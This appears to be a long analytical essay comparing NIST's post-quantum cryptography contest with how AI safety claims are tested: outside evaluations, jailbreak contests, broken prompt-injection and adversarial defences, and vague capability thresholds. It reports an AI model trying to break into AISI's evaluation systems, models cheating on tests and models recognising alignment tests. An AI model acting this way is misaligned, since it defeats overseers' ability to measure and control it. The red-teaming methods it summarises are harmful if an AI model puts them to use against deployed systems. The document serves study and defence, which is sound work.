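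METR's approval can also seem to cover more than it does. METR states that its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. Its report on Mythos 5.2 gives observations from 23 September, based on an early version of the model. Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR did the work unpaid. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

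Anthropic still decides what such findings mean for a release. In November METR published a separate assessment, based on much more internal information, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic had argued in September that its own measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, a decision Mowshowitz thinks was wrong. METR's estimate can't settle the matter because its range includes a doubling, and no outside body has the authority to settle it.

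The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models at developers' invitation. At the Seoul workshop, Stephen Casper of Harvard contrasted it with the EU's AI Office, which can fine companies and compel them to cooperate. Developers could in principle stop inviting an institute that embarrasses them, but the UK institute has published at least one unwelcome report, on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during its tests of Mythos 5.

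Governments can make up for limited access by repeating each other's work. Korea's institute and Singapore spent six months testing whether AI agents leak private data, using 12 scenarios and two independently built sets of tests. Both found that an agent can complete its task perfectly while leaking sensitive information. Few safety claims by developers have been independently replicated in this way.

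### Secret tests and hired auditors

Much less is public about testing by the US government. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers can submit advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an August meeting where officials reviewed the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reports that the threshold for testing is classified. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly what officials test for, what would count as failure, or what they have found.

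The framework gives the government no formal power to block a release, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

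Six companies signed a separate agreement in September that will bring in private auditors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan built around internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way of enforcing it. The plan had no dates until the companies agreed on them in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

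By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

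Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish an audit. Each company chooses its own auditor, as in financial auditing, but financial auditors check accounts against standards their clients did not write. Here the client writes the standards, and the auditor may start work before they are finished. The audits could be valuable if the auditors get access like that of Anthropic's own staff, but the announced terms don't guarantee it.

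### Contests that outsiders could enter

Developers have occasionally let the public attack a safeguard. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues) describes a first, invitation-only trial in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the early version refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic made the filters less strict.

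In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and let anyone try to jailbreak it. To win, an entrant had to pass eight levels, each by getting the model to answer a question it was supposed to refuse. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

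Attackers had spent a similar amount of time on the first trial and failed. Both the filters and the attackers changed between trials, so nobody can say which change made the difference. After the first trial, Anthropic could truthfully report that thousands of hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, but, as with the tweaks in NIST's contest, that was weak evidence about the next version it tested.

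Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a broader contest in March and April 2025 with the UK institute and several developers. Entrants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. They tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings, for example by revealing private data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which succeeded.

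Only about 3% of the attempts worked, but an attacker can keep trying. When the researchers reused the best attacks as a standard test, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much safer. The organisers kept the successful attacks private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can read the totals but can't check most of the individual results.

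OpenAI's contests have been more closed. In 2025 the company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions. Researchers had to apply or be invited, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Outsiders can therefore learn little from an unclaimed prize, because they don't know how many people tried or how close they came.

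Attacks that only partly succeed can still be informative. FAR.AI's testers now rarely get through all the safeguards on leading proprietary models. Instead, they find systems in which every layer of protection fails except one, so one new technique could defeat the whole system. In a contest that reported only complete successes, such a system would count as secure. The published partial attacks on HAWK were more informative than a result like that.

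### Reporting flaws without an invitation

People also find flaws outside contests, and they may have no safe way to report them. A developer's terms of use can forbid the testing that revealed the flaw, so the finder risks losing their account or being sued. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes adapting the rules that software companies and security researchers already use for reporting bugs.

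Under their proposal, people who find a flaw would fill in a standard form, giving details such as the system's version and how to reproduce the flaw, and follow stated rules of good conduct. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including harmful behaviour as well as security holes, and promise not to take legal action against anyone who followed the rules. A coordination centre would pass reports on to other companies whose systems might have the same flaw.

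A shared channel would help because attacks often work on more than one model, as many in Gray Swan's contest did. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI told the Seoul workshop that a published jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model still works on DeepSeek-V4 because nobody fixed it.

The centre would serve some of the same purposes as NIST's public comments on cryptography, since anyone could submit a report and others could learn from it. Disputes would be harder to resolve than in cryptography, where a forged signature either passes the check or doesn't, because a finder and a developer can disagree about whether an answer is dangerous enough to count as a flaw.

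### How these arrangements compare with NIST's

| Arrangement | Fixed target | Open entry | Public record | Independent judge | Power to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's contest | Yes, apart from small changes between rounds | Yes, for designers and attackers | Designs, attacks and comments; only some of NIST's reasons | Yes, and anyone can check most breaks | Yes, NIST can refuse to standardise a scheme |
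| Developers' own tests | No, new versions appear every few months | No | System cards and partly redacted reports | No | Only over their own releases |
| METR and the UK institute | One version, for a limited time | By invitation | Summaries and some full reports; Anthropic could edit or veto some of METR's | They reach their own findings, but the developer decides what follows | No |
| US government testing | Unknown | No | No | Government officials, by unpublished criteria | Not under the framework, though officials have used export controls |
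| Auditors under the September agreement | Not specified | No, each company hires its own | No commitment to publish | Depends on terms not yet announced | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 challenge | Yes, for a week | Yes | Totals and prizes | No, Anthropic judged | No |
| Gray Swan's 2025 contest | Yes, for about a month | Yes | Totals and analysis; most attacks withheld | Partly, since developers helped to sponsor it | No |
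| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | No, it covers any released system | Yes | Shared reports | No, the centre would mainly pass reports on | No |

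## How often have machine-learning defences failed under outside attack?

Few of these arrangements leave a public record comparable to NIST's. Academic research on protecting AI models comes closer. For about a decade, researchers have published defences against deliberate manipulation, usually with strong test results. A small group of other researchers has re-tested some of these defences, and nearly all of the ones they re-tested have failed.

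The oldest part of this record concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker alters a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, and the program mislabels it. For example, a few smudge-like stickers can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. A defence should either keep the label correct or detect the alteration. Anyone can check an attack by running the classifier on the altered pictures and counting its mistakes, which is almost as easy as checking a forged digital signature.

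The results depend heavily on how the testers attack. Many designers have tested their defences only against existing attacks, not adaptive ones, which are designed after studying the particular defence. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers will know how a system works, and NIST publishes every candidate in full, so attackers in its contest routinely adapt. Machine-learning researchers have had to learn twice to test defences this way.

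### Image defences from 2017 to 2020

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered pictures, from the first seven papers on the subject, and all ten failed. Two caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector, but the attack worked every time once the attacker took the detector into account. Six of the ten were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detectors.

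The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the defences whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but offered no mathematical proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six completely and one partly. All seven made adversarial examples harder for the usual software to find without getting rid of them. The other two used adversarial training, in which designers attack the model while training it and teach it the right answers. Even the better of these two mislabelled more than half of the attacked pictures.

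Carlini and many co-authors then wrote a guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and designers seem to have taken the advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether better tests had produced better defences, they selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated them all. Most added no protection at all. When told of the results, one team of designers did not reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

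Ten of the thirteen teams had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but many had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, writes that he had expected undeniable progress but found defences failing "in just the same way as before". He was most worried that designers now knew about the common fault but wrongly argued, at length, that their defences didn't have it.

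Carlini partly blames incentives. A researcher who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to break it, because nobody will publish the result. Each big conference was also receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, too many for the few reviewers who could judge them properly.

NIST's contest avoids part of this problem because outsiders do the attacking and can build a reputation on a single break. Attackers in machine learning mostly can't, because academics don't usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution, as Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoAdvExBench*. Attackers therefore publish breaks of eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences at a time. Even a paper with that many breaks may not satisfy reviewers. In his slides for *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini quotes one who objected that the 2020 attacks used only existing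 techniques. Arguably, the most important finding was that existing techniques could still defeat thirteen new defences.

Very few people do this work. Carlini agreed in a 2025 podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, that he had probably helped break more image defences than everyone else combined. He said that breaking one defence from a leading security conference took him an hour or two.

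### The same mistake with language models

By 2025 most researchers had moved on to language models. Some defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent acts against its user.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve of these defences. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences was a commercial Google product. The designers of most of the twelve had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and well over half the time against the rest. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the researchers' automated attack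 succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Designers of defences for language models often tested them against a fixed list of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier. They argue that a good evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence and "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Cryptographers also rely on failed attacks as evidence of security.

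Two papers from 2026 report similar failures. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites a separate study in which attacks got past all eight prompt-injection defences tested. *Self-Evolving Defense* describes a guard that almost completely stops a fixed attack but fails about one time in three when the attacker adapts. That second paper proposes a rival defence, which created an incentive to make existing ones look weak.

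*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests several published defences against attackers who know them. It presents this as a harder test than the designers had set, not as a correction, so some of the original figures may be accurate. But as with WalnutDSA, success against old attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand the next one.

### Are the failure rates comparable with NIST's?

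| Defences or schemes | Who or what decided the set | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors of altered images, 2017 | The first seven papers on the subject | 10 | 10 |
| Image defences at ICLR, 2018 | All accepted papers making a certain kind of claim | 9 | 7, one of them only partly |
| Image defences, 2020 | The attackers, who wanted a variety of ideas | 13 | 13 |
| Language-model defences, 2025 | The attackers, who wanted a variety of techniques | 12 | 12 |
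| NIST's first candidates, to 2023 | Everyone who submitted a complete package | 69 | 33 |

The attackers at least partly defeated 42 of the 44 machine-learning defences (95%), compared with 48% of NIST's 69 candidates. These rates are not directly comparable, because NIST's figure covers the whole pool of candidates, while the attackers chose which machine-learning defences to test and may have favoured ones that looked weak. Tramèr and colleagues say they reported every defence they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that held up, but they could still have selected weak ones unintentionally.

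This objection applies less to the first two sets because the attackers followed a simple rule. The 2018 set is probably the fairest comparison, but it is small. If each of the nine defences had a 48% chance of failing, seven or more would fail about 7% of the time. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for the failures of the ten detectors of 2017, though several used similar ideas and so were likely to fail together.

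Nobody knows the failure rate for all published defences. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers and found 211 that described clearly different image defences and came with code. By then, attackers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, but most of the others have probably never faced a serious attack. Testing them all would be difficult, because the team could get the code from only 46 papers to run. The rest usually depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. NIST's requirement that entrants supply working code and test values helps prevent this problem.

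Other differences make the machine-learning record look better than it should. The defences of 2018 and 2020 had passed peer review at leading conferences, whereas NIST accepted any complete submission. NIST's candidates also faced years of attack from many teams, while Carlini and three colleagues needed about two months to break the thirteen defences of 2020. The attacks on machine-learning defences worked in practice, but a cryptographic break can be purely theoretical. By cryptographers' standard, the two defences that survived in 2018 would also have failed.

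Machine-learning researchers have run a contest closer to NIST's. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes how anyone could submit an attack or a defence, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. This dealt with the selection problem, at least among the entries. But each attack produced one set of altered pictures for all the defences, so attackers could not tailor their pictures to a particular defence, whereas NIST's attackers can spend years on one candidate.

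### Carlini's comparison with cryptography

Carlini has often compared his field unfavourably with cryptography. In his slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he writes that cryptographers took less than six years to produce AES, which he calls "basically perfect", whereas machine-learning researchers, after more than six years, "can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads".

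The comparison is a little unfair, because AES won a contest and the broken defences were ordinary published proposals. Cryptographers publish plenty of bad ciphers too. But they ended up with a cipher they could rely on, and AES is still safe after this year's attacks by Anthropic's model. Machine learning has no equivalent of AES that a developer could install.

Carlini also uses a numerical contrast that he credits to David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, compared how likely an attack is to succeed in different areas of security. Carlini's version adds the point at which researchers would call a system broken:

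| Field | Chance of a successful attack | Broken if the chance is |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1, or one in two | 2^0, or certain |

A machine-learning defence can fail half the time and still count as a success, whereas a cipher counts as broken if an attack doubles the attacker's chance of success, even if both chances are tiny. Nicholas Carlini made a related point on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (*Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, 2025). He said that an attack on a cipher counts if it has even a minute chance of revealing something about the data, while his own attacks on models aim to recover all of a model's internal numbers.

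The table exaggerates how strict cryptographers are in practice. NIST chose Kyber and kept UOV although attacks seemed to have reduced their claimed security. UOV needed only slightly larger keys to restore that security, and in most cryptographic schemes a modest increase in size makes an attack require vastly more computation. Designers of machine-learning defences have no such adjustment, which may matter more than the low level of security their defences start with.

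In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, another set of slides, Carlini thinks machine-learning security may be less advanced than cryptography was in the 1990s, and places it at "crypto pre-Shannon". In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon defined secrecy precisely and proved what a cipher needs to achieve it. Before that, designers made ciphers complicated and hoped they would be hard to break.

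Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, repeats Carlini's phrase and asks whether machine learning can get definitions and proofs as precise as cryptography's. Image researchers have a definition, which usually limits the attacker to small changes in the picture. Evans called this a "very unnatural limit" in his 2018 talk, because a real attacker can make any change that works. The usual measures of a small change also correspond poorly to what people notice.

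The security expert Bruce Schneier was more hopeful. In his 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, he wrote that the field reminded him of cryptanalysis in the 1990s, when attackers broke new designs soon after publication. Cryptanalysis "eventually settled down" as people came to understand attack and defence better, and he expected machine learning to do the same. He also warned that the analogy was limited, because machine learning is much less mathematically sound. So far the evidence favours Carlini's view. Five years after the essay, Nasr and his colleagues were still defeating every defence they tried, and many designers had forgotten how to test.

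### Has anything improved?

Carlini says the field has "obviously" made progress. Researchers now know how to test an image defence properly, if they make the effort, and they have standard collections of attacks. The defences have improved too. On the podcast in 2025, he said that models with adversarial training usually label 50% to 70% of attacked pictures correctly, provided the attack is of the type they trained on. Models without a defence label close to none correctly.

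This is still poor protection against a determined attacker. If a model classifies 70% of attacked pictures correctly and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries four times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. But someone who wants a more reliable classifier for ordinary use may be very happy with 70%.

Certified defences come with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the label. Carlini names certified defences for large, realistic image collections as the result that surprised him most. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says the proofs usually cover only some of the changes too small for a person to notice, and that the methods need a lot of computing power. It concludes that no current defence is proven, practical and effective against the full range of relevant attacks. Cryptographic proofs have a similar limit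 when their assumptions exclude some real attackers.

For language models, the best evidence of improvement is that more designers now attack their own work. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims. *RATION* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what AI agents may do, gave its attackers a description of the defence and let two of the attacks run an agent up to 200 times per task. The 2020 results are a reason for caution, because designers had made similar efforts then and still missed the attacks that broke their defences.

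Defences that don't rely on the model's own judgement may do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that checks an agent's actions from outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards, compared with over 90% for many defences inside the model. The result is preliminary, covers one defence and comes from a different set-up, so it isn't directly comparable with the 90% figure. The small drop after adaptation is also a warning sign, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the old attack and should do at least as well. The difference may be chance, or the adaptive attack may have been weak. Athalye and colleagues listed similar oddities in 2018 as signs that a test of an image defence had gone wrong.

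In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider the objection that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that this may generally be true, but distinguish the average attack from the strongest one. Developers may have made casual misuse much less common while barely improving protection against the best attackers. A filter that stops most amateurs still prevents real harm, and even Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defence. But a claim that a safeguard prevents catastrophic misuse has to hold against the strongest attack.

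Progress on language models is hard to measure in any case. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that defences usually remain somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attack, but it does not rank them because researchers tested each one with different access and different budgets. NIST avoided this problem by measuring every candidate against the same few ciphers and hash functions. Researchers also tend to use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with people and found them no better than chance on average, so some published success rates may be much too high or too low. Nasr and his colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which makes their figures more trustworthy than most.

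An adaptive attack can't catch every error either. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows that whether a guardrail seems to help can depend on what text the guardrail may read during scoring, even when the attack stays the same. Examining the test itself might reveal this, but using a stronger attacker would not.

The shortage of skilled attackers may ease. In 2020 Tramèr and his colleagues insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI research agents that develop new attack methods by themselves, and presents them as a step towards automatic adaptive testing. Designers could then run a serious attack on every defence before publishing it, instead of relying on a few experts such as Carlini. They would still need to be wary when the agents found nothing, since Claude at first reported that it could find nothing against AES.

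## Where does the comparison fail because AI behaviour is not formally stated?

Researchers who attacked image classifiers could count the mislabelled pictures, but most claims in a system card concern events that are much harder to define, and therefore to count. This is a serious objection to borrowing NIST's method, because attackers in the contest know exactly which claim they are trying to refute.

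### Two claims in six parts

A cryptographic claim can fit in one row of a table. Open Quantum Safe's *ML-KEM*, a page from a free post-quantum software project, lists ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of NIST's main standard, with the security model IND-CCA2 and a claimed NIST security category of 1. IND-CCA2 is the security definition for encryption, but for a KEM the attacker has to tell the secret key hidden in a ciphertext from a random 32-byte string, instead of telling two messages apart.

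Anthropic claims that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR describes the threshold in terms of what a "well-resourced team" could do with the model.

| Part | "ML-KEM-512 reaches category 1" | "Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2" |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | One published specification with fixed sizes | One model, but the tools and filters around it can change |
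| Attacker's access | The public key, plus decryption of any ciphertext except the target | Use of the model, with no agreed list of tools or other software |
| Attacker's budget | Less computation than an AES-128 key search, about 2^143 gates | "Well-resourced", with no figure for money, people or time |
| Event that counts as success | Telling the real key from a random string | Replacing rare experts in making a new weapon |
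| Threshold | Clearly better than guessing | Apparently no published score |
| How to check | Run the attack on a small version, or recalculate its cost | Experts grade reports from trials that outsiders can't easily repeat |

Only the first part of the AI claim is reasonably precise. A "well-resourced" team could be a university laboratory or a state weapons programme, and the same model might help one far more than the other. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The qualification is honest, but it doesn't help a critic work out what evidence would reverse the conclusion.

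Some of this vagueness is deliberate. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on assessing the overall risk. Outsiders can refute a yes-or-no claim more easily than an overall assessment, though the change makes some sense because danger rarely rises suddenly at a single threshold. Anthropic's August risk report also lists updates to two of the thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, while NIST still uses the security categories it set in 2016.

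### Did the claim fail?

Suppose an outside team used Mythos 5.2 to write a plan that graders scored 6 out of 10 for feasibility, twice the best score so far. Anthropic could answer that a team member was already an expert, that the graders were lenient, that the plan would fail in a real laboratory, or that 6 is still too low to matter. Any of these objections might be right. A critic could just as reasonably argue that the existing 3 out of 10 was too high. With ML-KEM-512, a program that reliably picked out the real key would settle the dispute.

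A numerical threshold doesn't settle much if people measure the quantity differently. Anthropic's threshold for automated research involved a doubling of speed, and Mowshowitz still disputed whether the company had applied it correctly.

Testers can't check the weapons claim directly, because a real test would mean making a weapon, so they use substitutes such as graded reports and automated tasks. MCNAIR believes that the newest automated test for CB-2 was a task in designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Cryptographers also use substitutes, such as HAWK-256, but they can calculate how the work of breaking it grows from the small version to the full one. Testers have no formula for converting a grader's score into the chance that someone could build a working weapon.

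Simpler misbehaviour is also hard to count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor to detect models cheating on tests. Staff revised it several times because it flagged innocent behaviour, then tried it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. By contrast, a cryptanalyst who recovers a key doesn't have to estimate how often the key-checking program is wrong.

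A few AI failures are as easy to recognise as a forged signature. During one AISI cybersecurity test, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. This was clearly unacceptable, even without graders to judge it. But the incident could refute only a claim that such behaviour never happens, and a claim that it is rare could still be true.

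### What better wording would not fix

A developer could write a much more careful claim than the one about CB-2 by naming the model version, limiting the attacker to certain tools and 1,000 hours, and stating the score that would count as failure. Several differences from cryptography would remain.

An AI system can change soon after it is tested. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses a safeguard described in the system card for those models. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic planned to alter queries and steer the model, without telling the user, so that it would not help develop rival frontier models. Users objected strongly, and within 48 hours Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a visible switch to a weaker model. The change was probably an improvement, but any test results for the original safeguard no longer applied to the current one. Test records can also be wrong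 about what was tested. Anthropic later corrected the same system card because it had described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not yet in place when the company produced the published scores.

NIST's candidates change between rounds, but anyone can still download the specification for each version years later. Outsiders usually can't obtain an old combination of AI model, instructions and filters once the developer has replaced it.

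Whether an answer is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Anthropic lets organisations apply to use Mythos 5.2 for biomedical or cybersecurity research, so an answer that counts as a safeguard failure in Fable 5.2 may be what an approved researcher wants from Mythos. Harmless answers may also become dangerous when someone combines them. The security definition for signatures doesn't depend on such context, because any new forged signature counts as a break, even if the signed message is gibberish. A similar rule for AI, under which any answer on a forbidden topic counted as a failure, would be easy to apply, but filters that refuse harmless questions would score well under it.

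Most AI failures come in rates. One forgery refutes the claim that nobody can forge signatures, but one bad answer doesn't refute a claim that bad answers are rare. To test a claimed rate, an evaluator needs many trials. If *N* independent trials produce no failures, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 / *N*.

Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and supporting one in a million takes about three million. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use. An attacker won't choose questions at random, and a model that fails once in a million ordinary conversations might fail every time with one particular prompt.

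Cryptographers also deal with probabilities. They divide the work of an attack by its chance of success, as Bernstein did for LEDAcrypt. That chance is well defined because the referee in the security game generates each key by a published procedure, but there is no agreed procedure for generating the situations an AI system will meet.

An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a UK government test. Cryptanalysts don't face this problem, because an encryption scheme computes the same function in a test as in use. A model's good behaviour in a test could come from a general disposition to behave well or from a guess that it is being tested, and the result alone doesn't show which. Bad behaviour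 is easier to interpret. If a model breaks a rule even though it suspects a test, that counts against the claim that it follows the rule, although it might have treated the test as a game with no consequences.

### Nobody quite knows what a gate is

Cryptographic claims are less exact than they appear in the table. NIST estimated that an AES-128 key search takes 2^143 classical gates, but Bernstein points out that it never defined which operations count as gates. If fetching a number from an enormous memory counts as one gate, the gate count is much lower for attacks that use a lot of memory but hardly changes for an AES-128 key search. In its draft call in August 2016, NIST rated a collision search on a 256-bit hash function at 128 bits of classical security and 80 bits of quantum security. In the final call four months later, it put the same search at 2^146 classical gates, with no quantum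 speed-up.

This gap has caused years of argument over Kyber-512, which became ML-KEM-512. In April 2022 MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption centre, estimated that an attack would take 2^137 bit operations, 64 times fewer than an AES-128 key search needs. That November Moody (2022), in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, acknowledged "a very close call" if one counts only gates. NIST planned to standardise Kyber-512 anyway, because the attack needs a huge memory and the gate count leaves out the work of using it. NIST recommended the larger Kyber-768 as the default.

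Bernstein asked on the mailing list how NIST had reached this view. Moody's colleague Ray Perlner replied that two other teams' estimates suggested memory access would add "something like 20 to 40 bits" of security. Kyber-512 needed only six. In the worst case, other uncertainties might remove another 16 bits, but the total shortfall of 22 would still be near the bottom of that range. Perlner thought it unlikely that so much would go wrong at once. He described the assessment as "basically just our considered opinion" and did not think elaborating further would help.

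Bernstein (2023) then accused NIST of multiplying two costs that it should have added. His illustration uses made-up numbers. An attack takes 2^95 rounds, and each round needs 2^25 operations for calculation and the equivalent of 2^35 for memory access. The correct total is

2^95 × (2^25 + 2^35) ≈ 2^130,

which is too low for category 1. Multiplying the two costs within each round gives

2^95 × 2^25 × 2^35 = 2^155,

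and the scheme passes easily. According to Bernstein, NIST made this mistake when it added up to 40 bits for memory to MATZOV's 2^137. The 40 bits came from comparing rounds that include memory access with rounds that cost nothing, whereas MATZOV had already included the calculation in each round.

Bernstein's arithmetic is right, and his reading of the 40-bit figure is hard to dismiss because the figure came from NTRU Prime, a scheme he helped to design. NTRU Prime was also a rival to Kyber, so he had an interest in the outcome. Kyber's dimension can grow only in steps of 256, so its designers couldn't make Kyber-512 slightly stronger. Kyber-512's public keys take 800 bytes, and those of the next size up take 1,184. NTRU, another rival, had a 931-byte option. Without Kyber-512, NIST would have found it harder to argue that Kyber was the better choice.

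Later estimates did not settle the matter. Bernstein's *Structure of memory access in sieving*, a mailing-list thread from December 2023, included a dispute over a correction by John Schanck, one of Kyber's designers. Schanck had lowered his estimate for Kyber-512, including memory costs, from 2^152 to 2^142, but denied that this showed it to be weaker than AES-128. In April 2025, Carrier, Meyer-Hilfiger and colleagues (2025) reported an improved attack in *Selected Algorithm 2022 OFFICIAL COMMENT* that put Kyber-512 about 3.5 bits below NIST's requirement and the two larger sizes about 12 bits below theirs. Ducas, another of Kyber's designers, replied within hours that the estimate left out about 2.5 bits of one cost and 5 of another, and might assume arithmetic too imprecise for the attack to work. He concluded that attackers still had "a few bits to be gained" before they had convincingly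 brought Kyber below the requirement.

Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, show how little it takes to reverse such a comparison. In a simplified version of their model, the cost of an attack is

*T* × *M*^*c*,

where *T* is the time it takes, *M* is the memory it uses, and *c* sets how much memory matters. For ML-KEM-768, *T* is about 2^186 and *M* about 2^132. If memory is free (*c* = 0), the attack costs 2^186, six bits less than the 2^192 they use for AES-192. If memory matters as much as time (*c* = 1), it costs 2^318. The two schemes are equally strong when *c* is only 0.045, and a similarly small change reverses the comparison between ML-KEM-512 and AES-128. Their exact crossing point deserves little weight, because the 2^186 is a rough count of rounds and not of gates. But they prove a more general result. When two schemes change places in this way, no single rating can be faithful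 to the costs and also independent of how one prices memory.

None of this obviously endangers users. When Bernstein pressed the point in October 2023, Mike Ounsworth replied on the mailing list that ML-KEM-512's usefulness mattered more than agreement on how to count its bits of security. CRYPTREC (2026), a report for Japan's cryptography evaluation programme, judges that all three ML-KEM sizes have adequate security margins.

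The dispute is also much narrower than one about CB-2 would be. Everyone agrees which scheme is in question, what the attacker may see and what would count as winning. They disagree about the resources a calculation needs, and each side can point to the line where the other went wrong. Few of the 33 breaks in Bernstein's count were close enough to depend on the definition of a gate.

### Faults outside the definition

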